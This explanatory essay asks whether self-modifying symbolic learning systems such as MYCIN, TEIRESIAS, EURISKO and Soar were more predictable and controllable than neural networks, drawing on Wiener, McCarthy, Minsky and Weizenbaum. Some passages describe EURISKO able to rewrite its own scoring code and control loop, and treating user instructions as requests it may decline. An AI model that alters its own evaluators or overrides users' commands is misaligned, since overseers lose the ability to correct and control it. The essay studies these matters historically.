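# Were self-modifying symbolic learning systems more predictable and controllable?

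## What these systems were and what it would mean to control them

A self-modifying symbolic learning system is a computer program that stores its knowledge as separate, readable statements, usually rules, and adds, changes or deletes some of them while it runs. Artificial intelligence researchers built many such programs from the 1970s on. Knowledge stored this way is called an explicit representation because a person can read and edit it. A neural network stores what it has learned in large arrays of numerical weights, and a single weight means little by itself. It is natural to expect that people who can read a program's rules should be able to tell what it knows, predict what it will do, and correct its mistakes. A program can meet one of these expectations without meeting the others.

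Most of the systems used production rules, which have the form "if these conditions hold, do this". Davis and King's survey *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, first published in 1977, traces the idea to Emil Post, who proposed it in 1943 as a general model of computation. The survey divides a production system into a set of rules, a database of current facts, and an interpreter. The interpreter looks for a rule whose conditions match the facts and "fires" it, which means carrying out its action. The action changes the facts, and the search begins again.

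MYCIN, a 1970s medical program, used rules like "if a gram-negative rod is found in the blood, it is likely to be *E. coli*." The word "likely" makes this a heuristic, a rule of thumb that guides a search without guaranteeing success.

### A program of four rules that writes a fifth

A program that controls the heating in one room can serve as an example. Its database records whether the room is cold or warm, whether the window is open or shut, and whether the heater is on or off. The interpreter reads down its list of rules, fires the first one whose conditions hold, and returns to the top. A cold room warms up only when the heater is on and the window is shut.

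1. If the room is cold and the window is open, shut the window.
2. If the room is cold and the heater is off, turn the heater on.
3. If the room has just gone from cold to warm, write a new rule that repeats the last action whenever the room is cold, and put it at the top of the list.
4. If the room is warm and the heater is on, turn the heater off.

On the first morning the room is cold, the window is open and the heater is off. Rule 1 fires and shuts the window. On the next cycle Rule 1 no longer applies, so Rule 2 fires and turns the heater on, and the room warms up. Now Rule 3 fires. The last action was turning the heater on, so Rule 3 writes Rule 5, "If the room is cold, turn the heater on", and places it above Rule 1. Rule 4 then turns the heater off.

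Rule 3 does two jobs that every learning system must do. Its condition is the evaluator, which decides what counts as success, in this case a change from cold to warm. Its action handles credit assignment, which means deciding which rule deserves the reward. Two actions warmed the room, and Rule 3 gives all the credit to the later one. This is a heuristic, based on the fact that the action just before a success is often worth repeating. It is less reliable when many steps lead to a result. *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* (Grefenstette, 1988) addresses that problem in systems where long sequences of rules fire between rewards.

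On the second morning someone has opened the window again and the room is cold. Rule 5 is at the top, so it fires and turns on the heater. The open window keeps the room cold, so Rule 5 keeps firing, the interpreter never reaches Rule 1, and the heater runs all day.

No single rule here looks wrong. The problem started with Rule 2, which did not need to mention the window because the interpreter reached it only after Rule 1 had failed to apply. In a cold room, that meant the window was already shut. Davis and King call this unwritten dependence on earlier rules "implicit context". Rule 3 used an action that worked in that context in a situation where the context no longer held.

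Real programs worked similarly. *Adaptive Production Systems* (Waterman, 1975) presented production systems that add rules to themselves, and Davis and King trace a Waterman program that adds two single digits by counting. It starts with five rules. Given 4 and 2, it counts up four times from 2, writing a rule for the successor of each number it needs, and then writes a rule that records the answer, 6. It ends with seven new rules, all at the front of the list, and the next time it is given the same sum it answers in one step. The order of the rules matters as much as it does in the heating program. Davis and King note that the program would not add at all if the original fifth rule came before the first.

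### What each system could change

Some programs in this tradition had no counterpart to Rule 3. The best known is XCON, first called R1, which did not learn. McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes how the program took a customer's order for a VAX-11 computer, worked out which parts were missing or needed replacing, and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. Digital Equipment Corporation's manufacturing organisation used it regularly from January 1980. It had about 750 rules when Digital received it, and Digital's own trained staff then had to correct and extend them. XCON belongs in the comparison because it shows what it is like to use and maintain a large set of explicit rules that only people edit.

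Soar had a fixed version of Rule 3. In *Chunking in Soar*, Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985) wanted a single system capable of general intelligent behaviour, and gave it one way of learning, chunking, which turns the solution of a subproblem into a new production rule. In *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990) explain that chunking adds rules but does not delete, modify or replace them. Soar also cannot examine its own rule memory, which holds compiled code. Learning in Soar therefore cannot damage a rule that a person wrote, but it also cannot remove a mistaken rule.

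Classifier systems delete rules as well as add them. *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014) dates the first, CS-1, to 1978, when John Holland and Judith Reitman tried it on a maze with seven locations. Each rule's condition is a string of 0, 1 and #, where # matches either digit, so 1#1 covers 111 and 101. The rules start out random, and each carries a prediction of the reward it will bring. CS-1 handles credit more carefully than the heating program, keeping a record of every rule that has acted since the last reward and adjusting all their predictions. After every ten rewards, a genetic algorithm, a procedure modelled on breeding, picks two parent rules, favouring those with high predictions. It splices them, adds one of the offspring and deletes an old rule to make room. Rules that seldom win the right to act grow old and are deleted. The genetic algorithm itself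 stays as the programmers wrote it.

Douglas Lenat's programs went furthest. AM, from 1976, looked for interesting mathematical concepts by altering short pieces of code that defined older ones. 243 heuristics guided this search, and AM could not improve them. *EURISKO* describes AM's successor, a project that began in 1976 and whose results appeared in 1983. EURISKO stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, with a score called Worth between 0 and 1000, so one heuristic could examine and rewrite another, as if Rule 5 in the heating program could rewrite Rule 3. The loop that chose tasks and ran rules was also part of the knowledge base, so the program could change it. At first the program could also change the code that did the scoring, until Lenat set apart a small "meta-level" that the rest of the system could not modify.

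| System | Date | Builders | Purpose | What the program itself could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM | 1976 | Douglas Lenat | Finding mathematical concepts | Definitions of concepts, but not its heuristics |
| CS-1 | 1978 | John Holland and Judith Reitman | Learning by trial and error, tested on mazes | Its rules, by breeding new ones and deleting old ones |
| XCON (R1) | In regular use from January 1980 | John McDermott, with Digital | Configuring orders for VAX computers | Nothing; people edited the rules |
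| EURISKO | Begun 1976, reported 1983 | Douglas Lenat | Discovering heuristics and concepts in naval fleet design, mathematics, programming, chip design and other fields | Concepts, heuristics, its control loop and, at first, its scoring code |
| Soar | By 1985 | John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Allen Newell | General problem solving | Its rule set, by addition only |

Laird and colleagues called AM, EURISKO and Waterman's rule-writing programs "deliberate" learners because these programs treat their own improvement as a problem to solve. They classed Soar as a simple experience learner, with a fixed learning mechanism that does no complex problem solving of its own. The distinction matters for control because a fixed learning procedure is at least one part of the system that stays the same as the system learns.

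### Transparency, predictability and control

Transparency is how well a person can tell from the stored rules what the system knows and why it acts. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three levels at which a person might understand a system. They might be able to hold the whole model in mind and step through its calculations in reasonable time, understand each part on its own, or understand the learning algorithm. Explicit rules help most with understanding the parts. Each rule in the heating program makes sense on its own, and so does each of the 750 rules in a system like XCON to someone who knows something about computers, but only the heating program is small enough to work through by hand.

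Predictability is how well a person can say, before a run, what the system will do and how long it will take. Running time is included because each added rule gives the interpreter more to check. The heating program is fully transparent but still likely to surprise its owner, because the wasted heat comes from the combination of Rule 5, its place in the list, and an interpreter that stops at the first match. An interpreter that fired every matching rule would have shut the window as well.

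Davis and King found the same thing in working systems. They wrote that even for very simple tasks, reviewing the rules may not make the overall behaviour evident. They cite a family of programs by Allen Newell that simulate how people search their memory, in which some versions differ only by the exchange of two rules yet behave very differently. How well people can predict the effect of adding a rule also depends on how the interpreter chooses among matching rules. MYCIN works backwards from a goal and generally runs all the rules relevant to it, so the order usually does not matter and a new rule can go anywhere. Other interpreters give priority to whichever rule matches the newest facts, which also makes new rules easy to add but makes it harder to predict when they will fire.

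Control is the ability to correct, restrict or stop the system and get the intended effect. A correction can be made as planned and still not have that effect. Suppose the owner of the heating program comes home, finds Rule 5 and deletes it, leaving the heater on and the window open. Rule 1 now fires and shuts the window, and the room warms up. Rule 3 looks up the last action, which was shutting the window, and writes a new rule at the top: "If the room is cold, shut the window." On the next cold morning that rule fires repeatedly, although the window is already shut, and the heater never comes on. The room stays cold even though the owner read the rules correctly and removed the right one. Changing Rule 3 to put new rules at the bottom of the list would have fixed both faults.

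Davis and King asked, among other things, who traces a fault to a bad rule in a system that acquires rules, who repairs it, and whether anyone can tell if the repair will have side effects. Being able to edit the rules only partly answers these questions. Control also depends on whether the user or the system decides what the system does next. EURISKO treated a user's instruction as a very high-priority task on its own agenda, and in Lenat's words "the user can request but never demand". It handled interruptions quickly because some of its rules called for courtesy, but it could rewrite its rules.

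It is also possible to predict or limit a system's behaviour without reading its rules. After watching for a week, a neighbour who had never read a rule could predict that the heater will run whenever the window is open. A time switch that cuts the power after an hour would limit the waste however the rules changed, and the person who fitted it would not need to understand them.

### More controllable than what?

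A hand-written conventional program is the hardest standard for these systems to meet. Davis and King compared Waterman's rules for addition with an ordinary five-line procedure for the same sum, and found the procedure much easier to follow because its text shows the order of events. The rules need extra symbols only to stop other rules from firing at the wrong moment. Davis and King thought it was easier to see what knowledge a production system may contain than how it works, and that the reverse is often true of procedural programs. Rules are easier to alter, however. Many production systems still behave reasonably after someone removes a few rules, while removing an arbitrary procedure from a conventional program generally cripples it.

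Waterman's program differs from the procedure both in using rules and in writing new ones, so this comparison can mix up the effects of the two. XCON helps separate them because it never wrote rules, so its difficulties can only come from having many of them. EURISKO and Soar also have whatever difficulties come with learning.

Neural networks are an easier standard for symbolic systems to beat, but using rules does not guarantee that they will. Lipton argues that rule-based systems are not intrinsically interpretable and that, because human attention is limited, an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact network. This argument applies to understanding the whole model. It does not settle whether a person who finds a bad rule can change it more precisely than they could change a bad weight.

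The designers' own hopes are another standard, and a system could fall short of them while still being easier to manage than any network. Tambe and colleagues wanted a guarantee that learning should never make Soar perform worse, which they called the safety of chunking. Lenat made EURISKO's control loop accessible to the program mainly so that the program could improve it. Making the loop explicit helped EURISKO explain what it was doing and notice when it might be stuck in an endless loop, but Lenat reported that the attempts at self-improvement "always resulted in bugs".

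## The case that explicit rules keep a learning system understandable and correctable

Researchers were arguing about who controls a learning program well before most of these systems existed. One of them was Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, a book about control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked a belief he thought common among the public, that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He wrote that people who believed this often concluded that a machine's makers could step in at any time and change what it was doing.

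Wiener's main example was an IBM program that played checkers. It scored each possible move with a weighted sum of factors such as pieces won or lost and freedom to move. Between games it reviewed its record and looked for weights that would have fitted its wins better than its losses. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training it could clearly beat the person who had programmed it. He concluded that such programs escape the "completely effective control" of their makers.

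Wiener allowed that people might sooner or later understand every element of a machine's behaviour, but he worried that they might do so only after the machine had finished acting. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who cannot stand up because his muscles work but send back no information about the position of his body. An operator may have a working off switch and still not know when to use it. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner could go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He argued that where people cannot step in quickly, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

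Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will of its own and, apart from rare malfunctions, outputs nothing that people have not put in. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes a version that directs this last point at Wiener by name. Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to have belong to its programmer, who either specified them in advance or specified the rules by which the machine derives "subsidiary intentions" from the original ones. He wrote that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion too.

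Samuel was right that a program's behaviour comes from its programmer's instructions, but Wiener could have agreed and kept his own conclusion. The bottle factory pursues exactly the aim its owner gave it. In the heating program, Rule 3 wrote Rule 5 just as the owner had specified, so Rule 5 was a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense, but it still wasted a day's heat. Samuel chose how the checkers program adjusted its weights, but the weights it reached depended on the games. A programmer can write the instructions that lead to some behaviour without foreseeing it or being able to find its cause in time to prevent harm.

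Samuel's argument implies that if a program derives everything it does from its instructions by definite steps, someone could in principle trace a bad result back to its cause. How hard that is depends on what the program stores. The weights in a checkers program show how much mobility counts in its evaluation, but little about why. A program that stores its knowledge as statements, and records which ones it used, should be much easier to trace. Samuel did not take the argument in this direction. Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and pointed to the computer's large contribution to human progress. That was a fair comment on the computers of 1981, but very few of them ran programs that rewrote themselves.

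### McCarthy's reasons for storing knowledge as statements

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had already proposed a traceable program. In *Programs with Common Sense*, written for a 1958 conference, McCarthy (1960) described the "advice taker", which would solve problems by deducing conclusions from stored sentences in a formal language. He had not yet started programming it. Earlier programs had also manipulated logical formulas, but their heuristics were part of the program code, and McCarthy wanted the heuristics to be sentences as well. The main advantage he expected was that people could improve the program's behaviour "merely by making statements to it", while knowing little or nothing about how the program worked or what it already knew.

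One of McCarthy's reasons concerned the kinds of change a program can make. His example of the state of the art was Samuel's checkers program, which could adjust its weights, and could remember a position from a game it had lost and play differently the next time. The programmer had anticipated these simple kinds of change. McCarthy wrote that no existing or proposed method could discover something as abstract as the principle of the opposition, a general strategic idea in checkers.

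McCarthy blamed the representation. A network of artificial nerve cells or a program in machine code can represent any behaviour, but very few of the possible networks or programs do anything interesting. A small change in an idea may also need a large and complicated change in the network or code. McCarthy compared this to storing an animal's heredity as a set of blueprints, where most mutations would produce a wart, parts that did not meet, or a blueprint that nobody could turn into an animal. He concluded that a program has to be capable of being told something before it can learn it. This argument about learning applies equally to correction, since a fault that a person can describe in one sentence should take about one sentence to fix.

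McCarthy's other main reason was that the meaning of a statement depends much less than that of an order on its place in a sequence and on the current state of the program, which makes it easier for the instructor to add an afterthought. Orders do have advantages, since a machine carries them out faster and they do not rely on anything it already knows. But the heating program, for example, has orders as its rules, and it failed because a new order went to the top of the list. A program that reasoned from statements could be told that a cold room warms up only when the heater is on and the window is shut, and could use that fact wherever it stood in the list.

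McCarthy's worked example was a trip to the airport. The program starts with 16 premises, including that "I" am at my desk, that the desk and the car are at home, that home and the airport are in the same county, that one can walk around the home and drive around the county, and that I want to be at the airport. From these it deduces that walking to the car and then driving would get me there. It then acts on this conclusion because the last premise is, in effect, a rule that if a plan leads to something wanted, the program should carry out the plan's first step.

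In the discussion after McCarthy's talk, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said that the paper belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He asked why the conclusion should be to walk to the car when a taxi might be cheaper, and pointed out that the example ignored time and distance. He also thought McCarthy had put off the decisive problem of how a machine with millions of facts would pick out the relevant ones. McCarthy replied that he had never meant the example as a practical problem. He said that the conceptual difficulties already arose at this small scale, and that solving them would make it easy to add complexity.

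The taxi objection matters for control as well as for realism. In ordinary deduction, a new premise can add conclusions but can never remove one. If someone told the advice taker about taxis, it could deduce a second plan, and the last premise would lead it to begin both. Adding that the taxi is cheaper would make no difference, because none of the premises involves cost. To get the intended result, someone would have to know that the last premise existed and rewrite it. McCarthy's method therefore works better when the program is missing a fact than when it has to stop drawing a conclusion it can already reach.

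### Asking MYCIN "why" and "how"

MYCIN came closer to McCarthy's hope than any program of the 1950s had. According to *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, its designers, Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, wanted a simple, uniform way of writing heuristics that was easy to modify. They also thought users would accept the program only if it gave reasonable explanations as well as good advice.

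MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by members of the MYCIN project, describes how Shortliffe added a command that displayed the LISP code of the rule MYCIN was working on. The team then realised that an English version would show a doctor, at least in part, why the program was asking a question. In 1973 Gorry, a researcher whose MIT group had built a program to diagnose kidney failure, argued that experts must be able to see each step and fact in a deduction so that they can correct it. His argument impressed the MYCIN team. Randall Davis, who joined the project around that time, expanded Shortliffe's command into two questions, WHY and HOW.

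To identify an organism, MYCIN finds the rules that could do so and checks whether their conditions hold, asking the doctor when it has no other way to find out. As it works, it builds a "history tree" that records which rules it tried for each goal and, for each rule that failed, which condition failed. The doctor can use the WHY command to move up the tree towards the main goal and the HOW command to move down it.

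*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) gives an example in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism, and displays Rule 37. It has already established three of the rule's conditions, including that the organism is a gram-negative rod. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule gives "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8, where 1 is certainty) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. The doctor types WHY again and learns that the category is needed to identify the organism. The doctor then uses HOW to ask where two of the established facts came from. One came from Rule 27. For the other, MYCIN answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor had answered.

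MYCIN can give these answers because its rules have a regular form. The project's programmers built every rule from a library of 60 basic elements, and each element has a template that turns it into English. A new rule made from the same elements needs no new explanation code. However, the explanation program relies on what its programmers wrote into it about the interpreter and does not read the interpreter's code, so it would give wrong answers if someone changed the interpreter and forgot to update the explanation program.

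*Explanation* (1980), a chapter about the program Davis built around these questions, argues that a replay of the rules should count as an explanation, but only if each step is detailed enough to follow and still means something to the user. The chapter contrasts MYCIN with a program that diagnoses patients using Bayes' theorem. That program might be just as effective, but a list of its calculations would not resemble a doctor's reasoning. MYCIN's rules should be easier to follow because human experts wrote them while trying to describe their own thinking. This is a good reason to expect MYCIN's explanations to make sense to doctors, but it does not apply to rules that a program writes for itself.

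The chapter also puts accuracy ahead of readability, requiring explanations to show what the program was really doing even where a tidier story would have looked better. The explanations were not always complete. Some rule authors had ordered a rule's conditions so that MYCIN would look into certain matters first, but MYCIN kept no record of which rules they had arranged this way, so some of its explanations were cryptic. The MYCIN team later found that the rules left out the underlying reasons why a conclusion follows from its conditions, a separate weakness that Clancey analysed in detail.

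### Correcting a conclusion with TEIRESIAS

Davis's program, TEIRESIAS, was meant to let a medical expert find and repair a fault in MYCIN's knowledge without a programmer's help. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes one session from start to finish.

MYCIN has concluded that a patient with a blood infection probably has *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert says that *Pseudomonas* should not be on the list and that a *Klebsiella* and a *Proteus* are missing. TEIRESIAS offers to guide the search for the errors and starts with *Pseudomonas*. It displays the rule responsible, Rule 184, which gives weak evidence (0.3) for *Pseudomonas* when the organism is a gram-negative rod of a certain type and its category is unknown.

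TEIRESIAS asks whether the rule is correct, and the expert says it is. The program then asks whether one of the rule's conditions should have failed. The expert picks the first, because MYCIN should have concluded that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS displays the two rules that might have led to that conclusion and marks the condition that stopped each one with asterisks. The expert says that both rules are correct and that neither should have fired in this case, so a rule must be missing. Within a few questions, a general complaint about the diagnosis has become a request for a rule that would identify this patient's organism as one of the Enterobacteriaceae.

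An expert types a rule in English with two conditions: the patient has a primary infection of the blood, and the culture came from a normally sterile site. TEIRESIAS looks for keywords and misreads this as four conditions. It translates its version back into English, and the expert sees the mistake and corrects it with a few editing commands.

TEIRESIAS then compares the new rule with a "rule model", a statistical summary of existing rules on the same subject. It builds these summaries itself and updates them as the rules change. In the six rules summarized here, those that mention the site of the culture and the type of infection usually also mention where the organism entered the body. TEIRESIAS points this out and suggests adding a condition that the point of entry is the gut, which it takes from the patient's record. The expert agrees, but turns down a second conclusion that TEIRESIAS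 suggests for the rule.

After checking the rule for obvious faults, such as conditions that contradict each other, TEIRESIAS prompts the expert for the reason behind it. It stores the answer with the author's name, the date and the case. Davis added this step because experts on the project had sometimes been astonished by an old rule that seemed to make little sense. TEIRESIAS then reruns the consultation, and this time *Pseudomonas* is gone and both missing organisms appear. The new rule fixed three errors because it gave MYCIN the category, which made Rule 184 fail and allowed another rule that needed the category to succeed.

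This is probably the best demonstration of the case for explicit rules. The expert found the cause of a wrong conclusion, made a precise change and saw the result, all in medical terms. It was also an easy test. Davis had created the fault by deleting one rule from MYCIN, along with every reference to it, and had picked that rule to show many of the program's abilities. He thought correcting one rule at a time suited the later stages of building a system, when only a few rules are missing, and that working with groups of rules would be better early on.

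The session also shows how a successful check can miss a problem. The expert's rule had two conditions, and the finished rule also requires that the organism entered through the gut. Davis called that value a plausible guess that might be too narrow. Rerunning the consultation could not reveal whether it was, because TEIRESIAS had taken the value from the same patient. The rule models have a similar weakness, since they rest on the assumption that the existing rules are correct and are a good guide to new ones. Where that is false, Davis wrote, the system may "continue stubbornly down the wrong path".

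Davis said he had considered only briefly how a new rule might affect the rest of the knowledge base. It was seldom possible to calculate the effect even on a single consultation, and TEIRESIAS reran the whole consultation because that took less computation. Readable rules helped the expert decide what to change, but the expert had to test the change to find out what it did.

TEIRESIAS was also not meant to learn by itself. Davis described it as a program that listened to an expert, unlike programs that work out new rules from data. It learned only its rule models on its own, and it did not ask the expert to check the patterns it found, though Davis thought that asking might help separate accidental correlations from real ones. He also assumed throughout that MYCIN's interpreter was sound and would stay the same.

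### What explicit control did for EURISKO

EURISKO was a harder test of the idea because it wrote many of its own rules. Lenat reported three benefits of representing EURISKO's control loop explicitly.

The first benefit was better explanation. A user could stop EURISKO while it was running a function and ask what the function was for, why the program had called it and how long it usually took. MYCIN's WHY command gave the purpose of a question in the consultation, while EURISKO's answers also covered the workings of the program itself.

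The second was that EURISKO could enforce the assumptions Lenat had built it on, including that each rule was supposed to take about a minute to run. Each rule also had two tests of whether it applied, a quick one called IfPotentiallyRelevant and a more careful one called IfTrulyRelevant. This saves time only if the quick test is faster. EURISKO kept records of running times, so it could detect and correct a rule whose quick test took longer than the careful one. Lenat wrote that this had happened many times with rules that other heuristics had created. He expected it might also happen when new users added rules without fully understanding the system.

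The third was detecting infinite loops. EURISKO recorded the average time and memory that each function used, and how much they varied. When a function went far outside its usual range, the program could treat this as a sign of a possible infinite loop, even if the code had no obvious circularity.

The last two benefits are the most relevant to self-modifying systems because they concern faults in rules that no person wrote, but they are quite limited. A timing record can show that a rule is slow, but not that it is wrong or serves the wrong purpose. A programmer could time any kind of program. The explicit form added a statement of how the parts should compare, which EURISKO could check the times against. Lenat did not report how often the checks caught or missed faults.

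EURISKO also kept some of the information that TEIRESIAS asked experts to supply. The entry for one basic concept records that Lenat created it at 12:01 p.m. on 4 April 1979. When the program stored a new value, it could also store a justification, including whether tight time limits might have made the value inaccurate. Someone checking a doubtful entry could see where it came from and how carefully it had been produced.

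### Later versions of the argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, recommended models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules. Developers often train a model that nobody can read and then use a second, simpler model to explain its decisions. Rudin objected that the second model cannot always agree with the first, since otherwise nobody would need the first, so some of its explanations must be wrong. She also argued that on data with meaningful features, readable models are often about as accurate as unreadable ones.

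Her argument helps with one problem that MYCIN left open, the need for an expert to write the rules. A computer can learn a readable list of rules from data if its designers make it keep the list short. People can usually inspect the finished list before anyone relies on it, though, whereas the rules in EURISKO or Soar keep changing while the program runs.

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, defend explicit knowledge on a much larger scale. Their example is Cyc, the project Lenat turned to after EURISKO. People give Cyc selected knowledge and rules of thumb, and an inference engine deduces what follows, much as McCarthy had planned for the advice taker. Lenat and Marcus contrast this with the large language models of the time, whose output they describe as plausible but not necessarily correct. They write that even a long argument from a system like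 Cyc can be trustworthy, because people can inspect every step and audit the source of the knowledge behind it.

Lenat and Marcus also address an old objection about speed. Reasoning usually takes longer in a more expressive formal language, so most symbolic systems use a simple one. They report that Cyc can reason in real time in higher-order logic, a very expressive language that allows statements about properties and relations as well as about things. Their case for auditing depends on people having selected the knowledge, whereas Lenat's EURISKO wrote its own heuristics. They also don't think explicit knowledge is enough by itself, and expect that any trustworthy general AI will have to combine it with language models.

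## The case that learned rules are no easier to understand or control

Lenat and Marcus rest their case on a person's ability to inspect every step of an argument. By the 1960s some computer scientists already doubted that being able to read every line of a program was enough to understand it.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, was one of them, although he was writing in praise of computers. His *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas* (1967) attacked the belief that a computer can do only what it has been told to do in exact detail. His simplest example is an eight-line program that finds a square root by repeatedly averaging a guess with the original number divided by that guess. For the square root of 9, starting from 1, the guesses run 5, 3.4, 3.02. A reader can follow each line but needs mathematical analysis to show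 that the guesses will settle on the right answer. Even in eight lines, it is also easy to miss that the listing in the revised essay ends by printing the remaining error instead of the root.

Minsky's more serious example, Warren Teitelman's 1966 programming system PILOT, resembles McCarthy's advice taker. It let people change a program by typing statements of advice. Teitelman used it on a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a two-person boat, and the cannibals eat any missionaries they outnumber on either bank. The program tried various moves and preferred those that made "progress". At first the missionaries got eaten, so Teitelman told the program to reject a move if there are missionaries on both banks and the numbers of missionaries and cannibals on the first bank are unequal.

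Teitelman could add this statement without knowing much about how the program measured progress. Anyone can read it, but it works only if the puzzle starts with equal numbers of missionaries and cannibals, a condition it leaves out. With four missionaries and three cannibals, the program would reject a safe position, such as two missionaries and one cannibal on the first bank and two of each on the other.

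Minsky worried about how one piece of advice would interact with the rest. An earlier change might stop the program from measuring progress in certain situations, so that someone would still get eaten. The programmer could then study the whole program and fix the underlying problem, or type another piece of advice to cover the case. After enough patches, Minsky wrote, the programmer "begins to hope instead of know". He expected the problem to get worse once several people could work on one program from different consoles. Minsky said "There isn't any one programmer" in answer to the sort of claim Samuel had made to Wiener, that a machine outputs only what people put in.

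### Weizenbaum on programs that nobody understands

Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, thought this was dangerous. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) described the programs that governments and armies relied on, such as those that selected targets in Vietnam, as "enormous patchworks of programming techniques". Teams wrote them over many years, and by the time anyone used them, most of the original programmers had left and no person or small team could understand their inner workings. Weizenbaum thought Wiener had foreseen this.

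He concluded that people would make decisions by "rules and criteria no one knows explicitly", and that those rules would become immune to change, because a substantial change to a system that nobody understands will probably stop it working. His example was operating systems that everyone disliked but nobody could alter much or do without. Such systems can still grow, so each generation might pass a larger one to the next.

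People can have a program's full text and still not know the rule that decides a particular case. That rule can be the joint effect of thousands of lines, and nobody may ever have stated it. Weizenbaum developed this argument in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. A lecture slide from the University of St Andrews, *What computers shouldn't do*, illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. A person may know how Deep Blue works but not why it made a particular move.

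Weizenbaum made an exception for Dendral and Mathlab, which held expert knowledge of chemistry and applied mathematics drawn from explicit theories. Unless the program has an error, a user who disagrees with Mathlab's answer is disagreeing with a piece of mathematics, which the user can look up. With the Pentagon's systems, people had no such theory to dispute. When Weizenbaum's father invoked authority by saying "it is written", the son could at least read what was written, imagine its author, and disagree. Weizenbaum thought the Pentagon's systems in effect had no authors.

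The exception for programs built on explicit theories fits some systems in this history better than others. MYCIN's rules came from doctors, who could be wrong but could also explain their reasoning, and TEIRESIAS recorded who had added a rule and why. When EURISKO wrote a heuristic, there was no theory or expert behind it to question, and any justification the program stored was its own.

Weizenbaum's argument is mainly about size and staff turnover, though, and would apply to a large program that never learned anything. He also reported no study of people trying and failing to understand a particular system. Rosenberg made the claim more precise in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised. Rosenberg argued that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is using it and for what. An airline's booking system may be clear to reservation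 clerks but not to the analysts who have to modify it. Rosenberg also warned that structuring a program does not necessarily structure the process that produced it. In a self-modifying system, that process includes the program's own learning, so a tidy format for rules does not guarantee that anyone can follow how the rules came about.

### Wentworth's argument about labels

Minsky and Weizenbaum were worried about large programs, but an argument by John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, applies even to a model with five parts. His *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) starts from a cause-and-effect diagram of the kind that Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, made popular. In this one, the season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs. Rain or the sprinkler can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery.

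The diagram supports sensible reasoning. Suppose that in summer the sprinkler is on half the time, it rains one day in five whatever the sprinkler is doing, and the pavement is wet whenever either happens. The pavement is wet on 60% of days. If it is wet today, the chance that it rained is 0.2 divided by 0.6, or one in three. If someone then notices that the sprinkler is on, the chance of rain drops back to one in five, because the sprinkler already explains the water.

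Now replace the names with X1 to X5. The model says that the probability of any combination of values is

P(X1) × P(X2 | X1) × P(X3 | X1) × P(X4 | X2, X3) × P(X5 | X4),

where the bar means "given". The arithmetic is the same as before. With X1 fixed and X4 true, X3 has a probability of one in three, which falls to one in five when X2 turns out to be true. A person could do every calculation correctly without suspecting that it had anything to do with rain. Wentworth points out that the same structure could describe his sleep.

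| Node | In the pavement model | In the sleep model |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | Season | Season |
| X2 | Sprinkler | Room temperature |
| X3 | Rain | Exercise |
| X4 | Wet pavement | Sleep quality |
| X5 | Slippery pavement | Productivity the next day |

The names therefore do nothing inside the model. They help a reader only if each node tracks the thing it is named after, which the mathematics cannot guarantee. Wentworth takes interpretability to mean this connection between a model's internal parts and things in the world. For a neural network, finding a neuron that reliably responds to trees would be a success. He considers it basically the same problem to take the names off a causal diagram and work out what each node stands for. He adds that people may be lucky that neural networks are ahead, since nobody looks at an unlabelled network and thinks they understand it.

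The heating program has the same weakness. Its rules refer to an open window, but the program only has a value in its database, presumably set by a sensor. If the sensor sticks, the rules will be just as readable, but an owner who trusts the word "open" will look for the fault in the wrong place.

### Replies to Wentworth

Most people who replied to Wentworth's post accepted that names can mislead but thought his conclusion was too strong. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that the difference in interpretability is one of degree, and that the degree can matter. If one kind of model needs 5 unlabelled parameters to solve a problem and a neural network needs 5,000, the smaller model is obviously easier to interpret. If the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, the smaller model may still be easier to interpret, but nobody will understand either. Byrnes suggested a more modest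 title saying that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too". Wentworth agreed with another commenter that a probabilistic model of a given system would be more interpretable than a neural network, but still thought the main difficulty was the same for both.

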